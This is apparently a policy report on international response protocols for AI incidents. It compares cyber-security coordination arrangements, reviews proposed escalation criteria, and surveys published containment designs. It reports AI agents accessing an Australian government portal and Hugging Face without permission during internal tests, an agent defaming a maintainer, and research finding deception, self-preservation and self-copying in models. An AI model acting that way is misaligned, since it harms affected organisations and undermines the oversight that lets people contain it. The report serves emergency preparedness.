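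Personal trust disappears when somebody changes jobs, and politics can interrupt it. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. If an AI protocol relied on FIRST alone, its participants could lose touch with Chinese developers when US-Chinese relations were at their worst.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

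Analysts are more willing to share information if they can control where it goes next. The Traffic Light Protocol lets the sender use a label to limit further sharing. It came from a British government security centre, and other teams could adopt it easily because they could keep their own rules. In *ISTLP*, Stikvoort (2009) asked only that teams accredited by a European service recognise the labels alongside whatever classification system they already used. FIRST (2022) maintains the current version.

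| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and among its clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

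The choice of label could have affected who was warned in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had marked its email RED, the person who opened it could not have told a colleague without OpenAI's permission. If OpenAI had sent an AMBER email to Australia's national cyber security centre, the centre could have alerted other agencies that the agent might have visited, because a national team's "clients" include the organisations it serves. To warn response teams in other countries, the centre would have needed a GREEN label or OpenAI's permission. An AI protocol could therefore make GREEN the default for a short notification and let developers put technical secrets in a separate AMBER message.

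Tom Millar, an adviser at the US cyber security agency CISA, attributes the protocol's effectiveness to its simplicity in *On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*. He is not a neutral source, because he co-chairs the FIRST group responsible for the protocol, but an analyst can indeed apply its five labels at any hour without consulting a lawyer. The drawback of this simplicity is that the labels have little legal force. FIRST says they are not meant to affect freedom of information laws, so a journalist might still obtain an AMBER message from a public body. California and New York have laws that exempt AI incident reports from this kind of disclosure.

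### The EU's two networks

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 includes a cross-border reporting duty for cyber incidents that most AI reporting rules lack. Organisations that provide important services, such as hospitals and power companies, must send their national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must say in the early warning whether the incident could affect other countries. If it concerns two or more member states, the recipient should inform the other affected states without undue delay.

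Two networks then handle the incident. National response teams exchange technical information through the CSIRTs network (CSIRT is another name for a CERT). On the first day, they try to find out what is failing and how to stop it. The European Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network, EU-CyCLONe, brings together the officials who manage cyber crises in each member state. These officials assess the effects on society and prepare options for ministers. Under EU law, an incident is large-scale if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two.

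This division would have helped in the Medicare case, where technical staff were slow to alert the prime minister's office. Technicians are more likely to report a problem if they know which officials expect to hear about it.

In June 2025, EU governments adopted the cyber blueprint, a plan for large-scale cyber crises. It sets out who does what at the technical, operational and political levels, from preparation to recovery. The plan is a recommendation, so it coordinates existing powers and creates no new ones. EU-CyCLONe had rehearsed its part in the 2024 BlueOLEx exercise, which looked for gaps in the standard way of responding, according to Capacity Media's *EU tests cyber crisis response in major BlueOlex security exercise*. Such an exercise can be more useful than one meant to demonstrate cooperation, as long as somebody then closes the gaps.

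### The United Nations contact directory

Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* explains that each state can nominate diplomatic and technical contacts for the UN directory. The EU considers the directory most useful where two governments have no other way to contact each other, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

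The UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory is a modest tool, but it took nine years to set up. A UN expert group proposed it in 2015, and it launched on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had nominated contacts (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). By February 2025 it had 116 states and nearly 300 contacts (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025). By that October more than 120 states had joined (UNIDIR, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025), which left out roughly 70 of the UN's 193 members.

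The UN disarmament office tests the directory with a "ping", an email that asks each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It sent the first in June 2024 and another that December, and helped run the first simulation exercise in March 2025. The ping is a lenient test, because a contact could pass it and still answer too late to help with an incident that spreads in an hour. The mailbox that received OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion would have failed even this test.

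Dominioni describes tests and exercises but no use of the directory in a real incident. At the July 2026 meeting, Argentina said the directory's success would depend not only on regular pings but also on whether states trusted it enough to use it when needed. States also have no agreed template for their messages. A template would help officials who have never sent such a message, but many governments resisted anything mandatory because they wanted to control what they shared.

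The directory also does not include companies. When states discussed adding private-sector contacts, China and the United States were among those urging caution. OpenAI therefore could not have used the directory to find the right office in Canberra without going through the US government.

Dominioni thinks the negotiations succeeded because states agreed early on one feasible measure and worked out the details later. Governments could start an AI protocol the same way, with a list of contacts, but they would have to move much faster and include developers on it.

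### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the US company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its security software, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike intended the update to collect data on new attack techniques, but it made computers try to read memory outside the permitted range, and they crashed. About 8.5 million machines failed, according to CEPS's *Following July’s CrowdStrike outage, this is how we can avoid the next* (2024). Within hours, the outage affected airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services in many countries.

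Users noticed immediately because their screens turned blue. It was early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. It is unclear who first traced the crashes to the update. The cause may not have been obvious to everyone, because Microsoft's cloud service had suffered a separate outage the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024). Even so, CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

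CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* told customers directly how to find the affected machines and what to do with those that kept crashing. The company didn't need a government's permission or a diplomatic channel to send this advice.

CrowdStrike could withdraw the update remotely, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair all the others. Many crashed again before they could download the corrected file, so somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Customers' technicians did most of the recovery work.

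CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, almost 11 days after the update's release, the number of the company's Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. This figure includes sensors on machines that had never crashed, so it does not show what share of the broken machines technicians had repaired.

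Governments mainly helped information reach more people. In the United States, CISA worked with CrowdStrike on guidance and held online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies, according to CISA's *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, told Euronews (2024) that it was in continuous contact with member states and would follow up if they asked. This was useful because one briefing can replace hundreds of calls to a company whose engineers are busy, but it probably had little effect on how fast CrowdStrike stopped the fault. The UN directory was ten weeks old, and there is no sign that it played any part.

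CrowdStrike was right to give practical advice on the first day and follow it with a preliminary review on 24 July and a full analysis on 6 August, 18 days after the outage. The company also promised to release updates in stages and give customers more control over them, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*. An AI developer could similarly release a new agent to a few users first. That would not have helped in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was still testing the agent internally.

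The outage was large, but the response was unusually easy to coordinate. The fault was visible, and the supplier knew exactly what it had sent and had strong commercial reasons to act quickly. No attacker was trying to keep the machines broken. A protocol that could handle only this kind of incident would add little to what companies already do themselves.

### What carries over to AI

A hospital whose systems fail will probably call its usual response team before it thinks of an AI institute. Response teams should therefore hold emergency numbers for the main developers and know which signs suggest that an AI agent is involved. Developers' security teams could join FIRST, as other technology companies' teams have, but they would need a quick way to reach the colleagues who understand the model's behaviour.

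Using existing channels would also make sense. Vanuatu told the July meeting that the same few officials often run its part of the UN directory, the contact network under the UN cybercrime convention, its ties with other response teams and various regional arrangements. A separate AI directory would give them one more channel to monitor. Adding an AI contact to the UN directory would take less work, but states would first have to agree to widen the directory's purpose.

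Many countries have little else to build on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI risk incidents and sharing near misses. The study also found clear gaps in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises, though it may have missed confidential arrangements.

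The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to repair. CrowdStrike's engineers could identify the faulty file, explain why it caused crashes and replace it. Engineers do not write an AI model's behavior line by line, and the same model may behave differently when given the same task again. A developer can still act to contain an incident without knowing its cause, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

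Deciding when to switch the model back on is harder. Engineers who repair ordinary software can recreate the conditions that caused a crash and check that it no longer happens. If they retrain a model, they can show that it misbehaves less often in tests, but it may still misbehave in a situation they didn't test. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacked the same tendency. Patching still helps the victim, since Services Australia could repair the flaw in its server regardless of why the agent exploited it.

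Response teams also generally lack the authority to order a developer to stop training a model or hand over its logs, though they can warn it, advise it and ask it to suspend an agent. CrowdStrike withdrew its update voluntarily, so the outage did not expose this limit. In case a developer refuses to cooperate, a protocol would need to name a national authority with the legal power to act and give the response team a direct way to contact it.

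That authority may be hard to choose in advance. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI harms often lack clear categories and that no single body has authority over all of them. One of his examples is a cyber incident that disables safety procedures in a biological laboratory. A response team could restore the laboratory's computers, but it would also have to recognise the need to call health officials.

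## When an AI incident becomes international: the 2026 escalation criteria

In 2026 Gomez and colleagues proposed a flowchart to help officials decide whether other countries need to know about an AI incident. It has eight criteria and three possible results. Officials would escalate an incident when governments need to act together. They would send an alert when other countries or developers need a warning, or when the affected country needs information or help from abroad. They would discard all other incidents from the international process, though national authorities could still deal with them.

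The researchers wanted to reserve escalation for incidents that one country can't handle alone. They also wanted to find out how the design of escalation criteria affects which incidents officials catch.

### What the researchers borrowed

The 2026 escalation criteria draw on a comparison of the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and California's law with arrangements for disease, nuclear accidents, cyber attacks, finance, aviation, industrial accidents and disaster relief. The most precise model was DORA, the EU's law on computer failures at financial firms. Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours' duration or €100,000 in losses. Firms must also check every month whether smaller incidents with the same apparent cause add up to a major one over six months.

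Aviation offered a different lesson. Its investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, which encourages people to report near misses.

The researchers rejected some candidate criteria because they were irrelevant to the decision or because responders could not assess them in the first hours. Legal responsibility, for example, matters later, but two governments may need to coordinate long before anyone has established it.

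### The eight criteria

Officials work through the criteria in this order:

1. AI involvement: did an AI system help cause the incident, and how sure are the assessors? If they are unsure, they keep the incident in the process while they investigate. A hospital outage with traces of a possible AI agent would stay in.
2. Scope: does the incident fall in an excluded field? The proposal excludes none, so a fault in a military system would go on to the next step.
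3. Immediate triggers: has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody copied out the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that anyone has contained them? Does the developer lack a confirmed way to correct the system or shut it down? A single "yes" means escalation, even if nobody knows of any harm. A thief who copies a dangerous model's weights to an unknown server would meet this test.
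4. Pattern: does the incident share a cause with another recent one? If so, officials assess their combined harm. The incidents must fall within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical component, 60 days if they involve the same kind of use, and 90 days if different models behave in the same way. An example would be chatbots from three companies that all start telling patients to stop their medication.
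5. Severity: has the incident caused a recognised type of harm, and has any one type reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? The ten types range from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. An agent that cut off a city's water for a week would probably qualify for escalation.
6. Spread: has harm occurred in at least two countries? If not, is it still spreading across a border in a way that is irreversible or that another country must help to stop? Either answer leads to escalation, and other cross-border spread leads to an alert. A faulty medical model that hospitals in five countries are using would meet this test once it had harmed patients in two of them.
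7. Permanent damage: has the incident stopped but left irreversible damage that affects other countries? If an agent destroyed one country's shipping records and foreign ports relied on them, officials would escalate.
8. Near miss: did something narrowly prevent level 4 or 5 harm, and could the same failure occur in other developers' systems or other countries? If so, officials send an alert. An example would be a safety lock that blocks an agent's command to a power station when other developers' agents use the same software.

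The immediate triggers cover cases where the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. These are good reasons for acting early. The severity test is harder to justify because it requires escalation of any level 4 harm, even when one country can cope alone, which conflicts with the researchers' aim. A severe train accident involving AI could become an international matter only because many people died. Unless the spread or permanent damage test also applied, sending an alert would fit the aim better than escalation.

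For permanent damage, Gomez and colleagues propose a number, D, for the share of the original state that nobody can recover. It runs from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). Officials estimate D separately for four tasks:

- stopping the harmful process
- regaining control of the system
- restoring the model and data
- restoring the state of society, such as public trust

If nobody can regain control, D is automatically 1 for the last two tasks. On the first day, officials use the highest value that fits the evidence and lower it later if they can.

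The researchers also give a formula for the total damage, *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ. *C* is the cost per affected person or organisation, *N* is the number affected, *D* is the share of the damage that is permanent, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new stable state. If an incident cost each of 1,000 firms €10,000, a fifth of the damage were permanent, and reaching a stable state cost €3 million, the total would be €5 million. The formula is only for explanation, because officials rarely know these figures when they have to decide. The first decision depends on the worst-case estimate of *D*.

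### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues then applied the flowchart to ten cases, nine of them from a public database of AI incidents.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries (2025) | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children (2026) | Escalate | Many smaller harms, in at least 12 jurisdictions |
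| Researchers found an exposed database of AI agents' accounts at Moltbook (2026) | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users (from 2025) | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An agent publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code (2026) | Alert | Similar agents could do worse |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India (2025) | Discard | No established AI involvement |
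| Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets (2024) | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada after OpenAI allegedly did not pass on a warning sign (2026) | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence (2024–26) | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Russian-linked websites planted false stories for AI models to learn from (from 2024) | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

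The flowchart worked best for sudden events in which the AI system's role was clear. In several other cases, the researchers applied their own rules inconsistently. They discarded the military case, probably the most severe of the ten, as out of scope, even though the flowchart excludes no field. They also discarded the ricin case because AI involvement was unknown, although their first criterion keeps uncertain cases in the process. They then suggested adding a "hold for investigation" result, which would help.

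The case of the defamed maintainer raises a similar problem. The researchers did not apply the immediate trigger for lost control because they decided that the developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it used. It is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that an unknown developer could shut the agent down, so a strict reading of the rule would have required escalation.

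The researchers give two accounts of which test led to escalation for the Grok images. In one place they say it was the severity test, but elsewhere they say that the images only reached level 3 and that cross-border spread was decisive. If the people who designed the criteria had this much difficulty applying them, officials using them for the first time at night would probably have more.

Nearly every case was missing information, usually because someone who had it, such as a developer with private logs, had not shared it. In the espionage case, Anthropic was the developer and also detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings, so outsiders could not verify its main claims. Indian investigators or OpenAI might hold the ricin suspect's chatbot history, if he had one.

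Other information did not exist. Nobody could establish whether each person who had a breakdown would have had one without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. The worldwide figure did not show how many of these users AI had harmed, or in which countries.

The spread test includes the question of how well each country could handle an AI incident, but no one had assessed this. For disease outbreaks, countries report to WHO each year on 15 capacities. The researchers recommend a similar self-assessment for AI, which would be much easier to complete before an emergency than during one.

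The tests show where the criteria are unclear, but not how often officials would apply them correctly. The researchers chose the cases, and most were already well known. The cases did not include a typical month of minor faults, so the tests give no false alarm rate. No independent panel judged what the correct results were, and nobody checked whether two officials would reach the same result. The two Russian cases also overlap, so they are not two independent successes. There is no public evidence that any government had used the criteria by 4 December 2026.

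### What current rules can miss

The clearest gap in current rules concerns the theft of model weights. California requires developers to report it only once somebody has been hurt. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which can include weight theft. That is better than waiting for harm, but a thief could copy the files many times in five days. The proposed immediate trigger would work better if the developer notices the theft.

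Rules that assess one event at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might not count as a severe incident, but together the images harmed many people. The binding EU and Californian rules have no method for adding up such events. The pattern test does, although the severity scale still measures distress and loss of dignity poorly. The scale also gives the same score whether the victim is a child or an adult, which Gomez and colleagues recommend changing.

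The time limits in the pattern test could also expire before anyone connects related incidents. Intelligence analysts and journalists linked the Russian operations months or years after some of them took place, when the 90-day limit could already have passed. Three of the four database entries involved had left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. The flowchart has no way to reopen an assessment after the limit expires. A simple remedy would be to let new evidence restart it.

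Some harms are continuous. If chatbots harm a few users in many countries every week, the spread test is always met, and officials would learn nothing new from permanent escalation. The researchers suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses rise above a set level. Regulators could likewise investigate if the share of ChatGPT users showing signs of psychosis or mania doubled within a month. But each developer now in effect sets its own baseline, and a baseline can make existing harm look acceptable, so public authorities should set it instead, with medical advice.

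Legal wording can also delay escalation. Under EU law, a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer looking at logs can't easily tell whether that has happened. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce's summary of its own work, recommends agreeing on measurable signs in advance. For example, regulators could require a report whenever an agent accesses more than a certain number of medical records.

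### The Medicare incident in the flowchart

The flowchart would have produced no result on 18 June, because the process begins only when somebody detects an incident and nobody had yet detected this one.

If Australian staff had caught the agent while it was still active, they might have escalated under the spread test, because they could have blocked it from their own server but only OpenAI, in another country, could have stopped it from trying other servers. OpenAI might have reached a different conclusion at the same moment, because it could probably have ended its own test without foreign help.

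By 12 August, OpenAI had an internal record of the intrusion and knew that AI was involved. None of the immediate triggers clearly applied. Considered alone, the intrusion was well below level 4, had stopped, and had affected one country. The near miss test probably didn't apply either, because the portal held no patient records.

There was still a case for an alert. OpenAI had the agent's logs and Australia had the server, so neither could fully investigate without the other. Gomez and colleagues count such an information gap as grounds for an alert. On that basis, OpenAI should have sent one by 12 August, 29 days before its email.

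The pattern test could have led to escalation on the same day. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face about three weeks after the Medicare intrusion, also during an internal test. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review that it began because of that attack, so it would have struggled to argue that the two were unrelated. The two incidents had affected organisations in the United States and Australia, which would meet the spread test if reading and writing files without permission counts as harm. It should count, but the list of harm types is unclear on this, and a company assessing itself would have had a reason to decide that it doesn't.

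The criteria would have given the same results on 10 September, when OpenAI's email reached Australia, but the Australian government could by then have applied them itself if anyone had read the email that day. OpenAI and METR had already published their reports on Hugging Face, so Australian officials could have spotted the pattern without OpenAI's help. The flowchart's first question might also have stopped staff from treating the email as an ordinary report of a faulty server.

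The criteria could therefore have justified an alert, and arguably escalation, about a month before OpenAI's email. But no international office existed to receive one, so OpenAI would still have had to contact Australia directly.

### False alarms and late alarms

Officials who wait for stronger evidence before escalating will raise fewer false alarms but will raise some real ones too late. How much evidence they should require depends on how much damage each mistake does. If a late alarm does 19 times as much damage as a false one, officials should escalate once there is a one-in-20 chance that the incident is real. If both mistakes do equal damage, they should wait until the chance reaches one in two.

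For the events covered by the immediate triggers, a late alarm could easily be far more than 19 times as harmful as a false one, so officials should accept many false alarms. For a minor intrusion that has ended, they can check the facts first, as long as they set a deadline. Alerts make this policy easier to follow because a government can warn others without convening ministers or asking anyone to switch off a model.

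Gomez and colleagues deliberately let users change the flowchart's threshold values to suit their own tolerance for risk. This could make the criteria easier for governments to adopt, but two neighbouring countries could use the same flowchart and still disagree about the same incident. Governments should agree on fixed values at least for the immediate triggers, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever a country's tolerance for risk.

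Governments will probably set some of the other thresholds wrong at first. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes how thresholds can in theory be based on agreed limits on unacceptable risks, then refined with evidence from monitoring real incidents. To collect that evidence, governments would need to record the incidents they dismissed as well as those they escalated, and check later which turned out to be serious.

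## What a protocol would contain: the published designs

None of the main published designs is a complete international protocol. Most were written for one government or for governments in general. Together they contain most of the parts a protocol needs, but they differ on who should be in charge, and none explains how one country could make another country stop one of its own developers.

### The designs and their evidence

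The most detailed design, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), is for the United States. It would require developers to write a "national security case" before they release a model. In it, the developer would claim that the model poses no serious threat, for example because it can't help an amateur attack a power grid, and give evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If the developer found somebody using the model to plan such an attack, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack failed. The agency would coordinate containment and investigate the cause, and it could make all relevant developers improve their safeguards.

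This definition gives staff a fairly clear test to apply. It also encourages developers to claim as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the government review each case and insist on some broad claims. More seriously, the plan covers only publicly released models. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face during internal tests, so the company would not have had to report either incident.

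The evidence for the plan is a comparison with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours, and nuclear operators must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. These deadlines show that fast reporting is practical, but not that the same rules would work for AI. The comparison also shows that governments can be slow to learn from an incident. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant led to new fire safety rules only in 1980.

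RAND, an American research organisation, has concentrated on loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) look for gaps in detection, escalation and containment. They cite research that found early signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Their broad recommendations include agreeing on a definition of loss of control and preparing containment measures that are "rapid and flexible".

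Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack and COVID-19, and interviewed crisis experts. They concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. Three cases can't prove this, but the conclusion fits the Ebola and CrowdStrike responses. Their main aim is to get better rules after a crisis, so some of their tools are for negotiators. They recommend drafting treaties in advance. The United States did this for HFCs, a group of gases covered by the treaty on the ozone layer, and had a draft ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase the gases down.

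The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a private discussion in December 2025 among 36 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in 12 countries. Its recommendations had notable support among the participants but were not a consensus. The speakers are anonymous, so readers can't tell which recommendations the companies opposed.

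The idea of an emergency playbook comes from Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article based on disaster law. Truby argues that governments already have the legal tools and can borrow the rest from treaties on disease, nuclear accidents, telecommunications and cybercrime. The article outlines the playbook in a few paragraphs and doesn't test it.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about how officials might behave. In three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyber attacks. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Three sessions in Western Europe are a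 small sample, but a real cabinet could easily make the same mistake.

| Part | Main designs | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Ortega; Truby | Named offices at developers and in every government, reachable at all hours |
| Notification | Ortega | What happened, its effects and what the developer has done, within 24 hours |
| Severity scale | Truby | A basic shared scale, with no levels specified |
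| Declaring an emergency | Truby; Wilkinson and colleagues | A global coordinator; national powers with automatic triggers |
| Containment | Wilkinson and colleagues; Ortega | Shutdown tools and temporary restrictions; coordination by a government agency |
| Technical assistance | Wilkinson and colleagues | Expert teams that work across borders |
| Confidentiality | The Future Society | Trusted intermediaries that remove companies' names |
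| Protection for those who report | The Future Society; Somani and colleagues | Whistleblower laws and safe channels |
| Public communication | Truby | Prepared alerts from senders that people can verify |
| Investigation | Ortega | Access to logs, documents and the model |
| Exercises | The Future Society; Wilkinson and colleagues | Regular drills and simulated crises |

### What the first message should contain

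Ortega's notification goes to an agency that already knows the developer and can ask for more. A foreign government may know neither the developer nor the model, so an international notification needs a little more:

- the sender's name and a telephone number that somebody will answer
- what failed, where and when
- why the sender suspects an AI system, and how sure it is
- whether the activity is continuing or spreading
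- network addresses or other traces that a developer can compare with its logs
- what the sender has done and what it wants the recipient to do
- how far the recipient may pass the message on

All of this could fit on one page. The network addresses are probably the most useful item, because a developer can use them to check whether it was involved without knowing anything about the victim.

The designs differ on how quickly information should be shared. Truby wants countries and companies to exchange essential information in "minutes, not days", while Ortega allows developers a day so that they can consult experts and check the national security case. A day is reasonable for an intrusion that has ended but too long for one that is still spreading. A protocol could vary the deadline, as the American nuclear rules do, with one hour for an active incident and 24 hours for all others.

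They also disagree about near misses. Ortega would make developers report any near miss that weakens a safety claim. The Future Society would require reports only of severe incidents and leave near misses to voluntary channels, which would limit the number of messages. But a company has little reason to volunteer that its safeguards failed. A better compromise would be to require domestic reports of near misses and share them with other countries only when those countries face the same danger.

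### Severity scales and emergency declarations

Officials can choose from several scales, which measure different things. Gomez and colleagues grade harm from one to five. China's guidelines have four levels. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks loss of control as deviation, bounded or strict, according to how severe and lasting it is.

A harm scale used alone would mislead responders in the first hours. Suppose one agent has deleted a hospital's appointments and its developer has already shut it down, while another has done no damage but is copying itself to new servers. The hospital incident has caused more harm, but the self-copying agent needs attention first. INES partly solves this problem for nuclear events by counting the safety layers that remain.

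A scale for AI incidents could give two ratings, one for the harm so far and one for whether the system has stopped, is active but can be stopped, or is active and cannot be stopped. An early rating might be "harm 2 to 4, active, control unknown". Officials could issue it before anyone had counted the victims, and other governments could use it to judge whether they needed to act immediately.

Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. Read literally, this definition would exclude an AI agent that its home government could switch off but hasn't. A better test would be whether the affected countries can stop the harm themselves.

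Truby would put a global coordinator within the UN system, because an AI emergency could cross alliances and poorer countries would need help. Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on national powers that start automatically when an event meets preset conditions. Automatic triggers are fast and make it harder for a minister to delay, but a badly chosen trigger could shut down a service needlessly. Wilkinson and colleagues would therefore make the powers subject to court oversight and strict transparency rules. The two approaches are compatible, since a UN coordinator could warn and convene governments while only national authorities gave orders.

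The designs conflict more directly on what AI safety institutes should do. Wilkinson and colleagues want to give them formal roles in responding to crises. The Future Society warns that developers let the institutes test models by choice, partly because the institutes can't punish them. If an institute could order a shutdown, developers might stop cooperating. The simplest solution is for the institute to advise and a regulator to give the order, as long as the regulator can also be reached at night.

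Governments also have to decide which emergency plan to use. China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Many other governments would probably use their cyber plan. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that this is a mistake. If a chatbot teaches somebody to make a biological weapon, nobody has broken into a computer, so a cyber plan could put the wrong people in charge.

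### Who can stop a model

Wilkinson and colleagues say developers should build two tools in advance. A circuit breaker trips when a model starts to produce a particular kind of dangerous output, such as the solution to a problem blocking a chemical attack. A kill switch shuts down or pauses the whole system. The circuit breaker causes less collateral damage, but it works only for dangers the developer anticipated.

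Responders also have choices between these two extremes. From the narrowest to the broadest, a developer can:

1. block one user or stop one group of agents
2. cut all its agents' access to outside networks
3. suspend the agent product
4. suspend the model itself

A data centre can also disconnect the machines running the model. Broader measures are more likely to work but harm more people, because hospitals elsewhere may rely on the same model. A protocol should therefore start with the narrowest measure likely to stop the harm, and move to the next if that has not worked within a set time.

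Ortega's plan is milder than the phrase "emergency containment" suggests. In its worked example, criminals use a model to prepare fraudulent emails to power company staff. The developer blocks the criminals and calls the agency six hours after discovering the plot. The agency then warns the power company and gives the criminals' details to the police. It never orders the developer to do anything during the emergency, so the example doesn't show what would happen if the developer refused an order. Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, which comes closer to what governments would need if a developer refused.

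Before ordering a data centre to act, somebody has to know which one is involved, and that can be hard to find out. According to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Somani and colleagues recommend tracking computing resources, and Wilkinson and colleagues mention chips that report their own use, though these don't yet exist at scale. Even with good tracking, containment could fail if an AI system had gained control of many machines before anyone noticed.

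Models with publicly available weights are even harder to deal with. The second round of the European exercises introduced one that matched FlowGPT, and Shamir and colleagues found that governments lost the leverage they had in the first round. Ortega leaves such models for later research. A protocol can still help governments warn potential victims and repair weak systems in these cases. Truby would also switch critical infrastructure to manual control.

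### Help, secrecy and people who report

Wilkinson and colleagues propose teams of technical experts who could work across borders, hosted by the international network of AI safety institutes. The teams would start with allies that already share intelligence, which would be quickest but would leave out many countries with the fewest experts of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest regional crisis centres and shared laboratories for investigating incidents, which would partly make up for this. The teams would also need access to the developer's engineers, on terms like those in the nuclear assistance convention.

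For sensitive information, The Future Society recommends intermediaries like those in cybersecurity, which collect reports from many companies and share the lessons without naming the companies. This suits learning from past incidents but not emergencies, when a hospital, for example, needs to know whose agents are in its network. A protocol would need a fast channel for telling a few officials who the developer is, and a slower one for giving everyone an anonymous account.

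The same experts wanted governments to cancel non-disclosure agreements that companies use to stop staff reporting AI hazards to the authorities. An international protocol should count foreign contact points among those authorities. Developers also need protection, because they may hesitate to share details of an incident with competitors for fear of breaking competition law. The Future Society proposes a legal exemption for safety information, but it does not fully resolve the question of liability.

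### The public, the investigation and practice

People may not trust official messages during an AI emergency, because an AI system could be producing convincing fakes. Truby suggests registering trusted senders in advance, preparing alert templates and keeping older methods such as radio available. The officials in the European exercises found that specific, practical advice for the people most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. For example, a hospital patient needs to know where to go more urgently than which AI model is involved.

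Once the danger has passed, investigators need evidence from inside the company. In Ortega's example, the agency starts its inquiry 20 days after the first report. It obtains the full record of the criminals' prompts and the model's answers, tries variations to find out how the criminals got around the safeguards, and turns the results into new tests for all developers. Ortega accepts that current tools can't reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer, so the agency could learn how the safeguards failed without fully understanding the model.

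Such access would be much harder to get across borders. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China can't accept checks that give outsiders its developers' confidential model weights, and the United States has little incentive to constrain its own industry through international agreements. Investigators from the affected countries could instead write the questions and tests, have the developer's government run them, and receive the results. They would have to trust that government, though they could ask it to repeat some tests while they watched.

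Most of these parts would fail without practice. According to The Future Society, many organisations have never tested their response plans, and companies should have to show that they can respond before they release a high-risk system. Open Forum adds that developers and data centre operators often don't know the people who manage national emergencies, and shouldn't meet them for the first time in a crisis.

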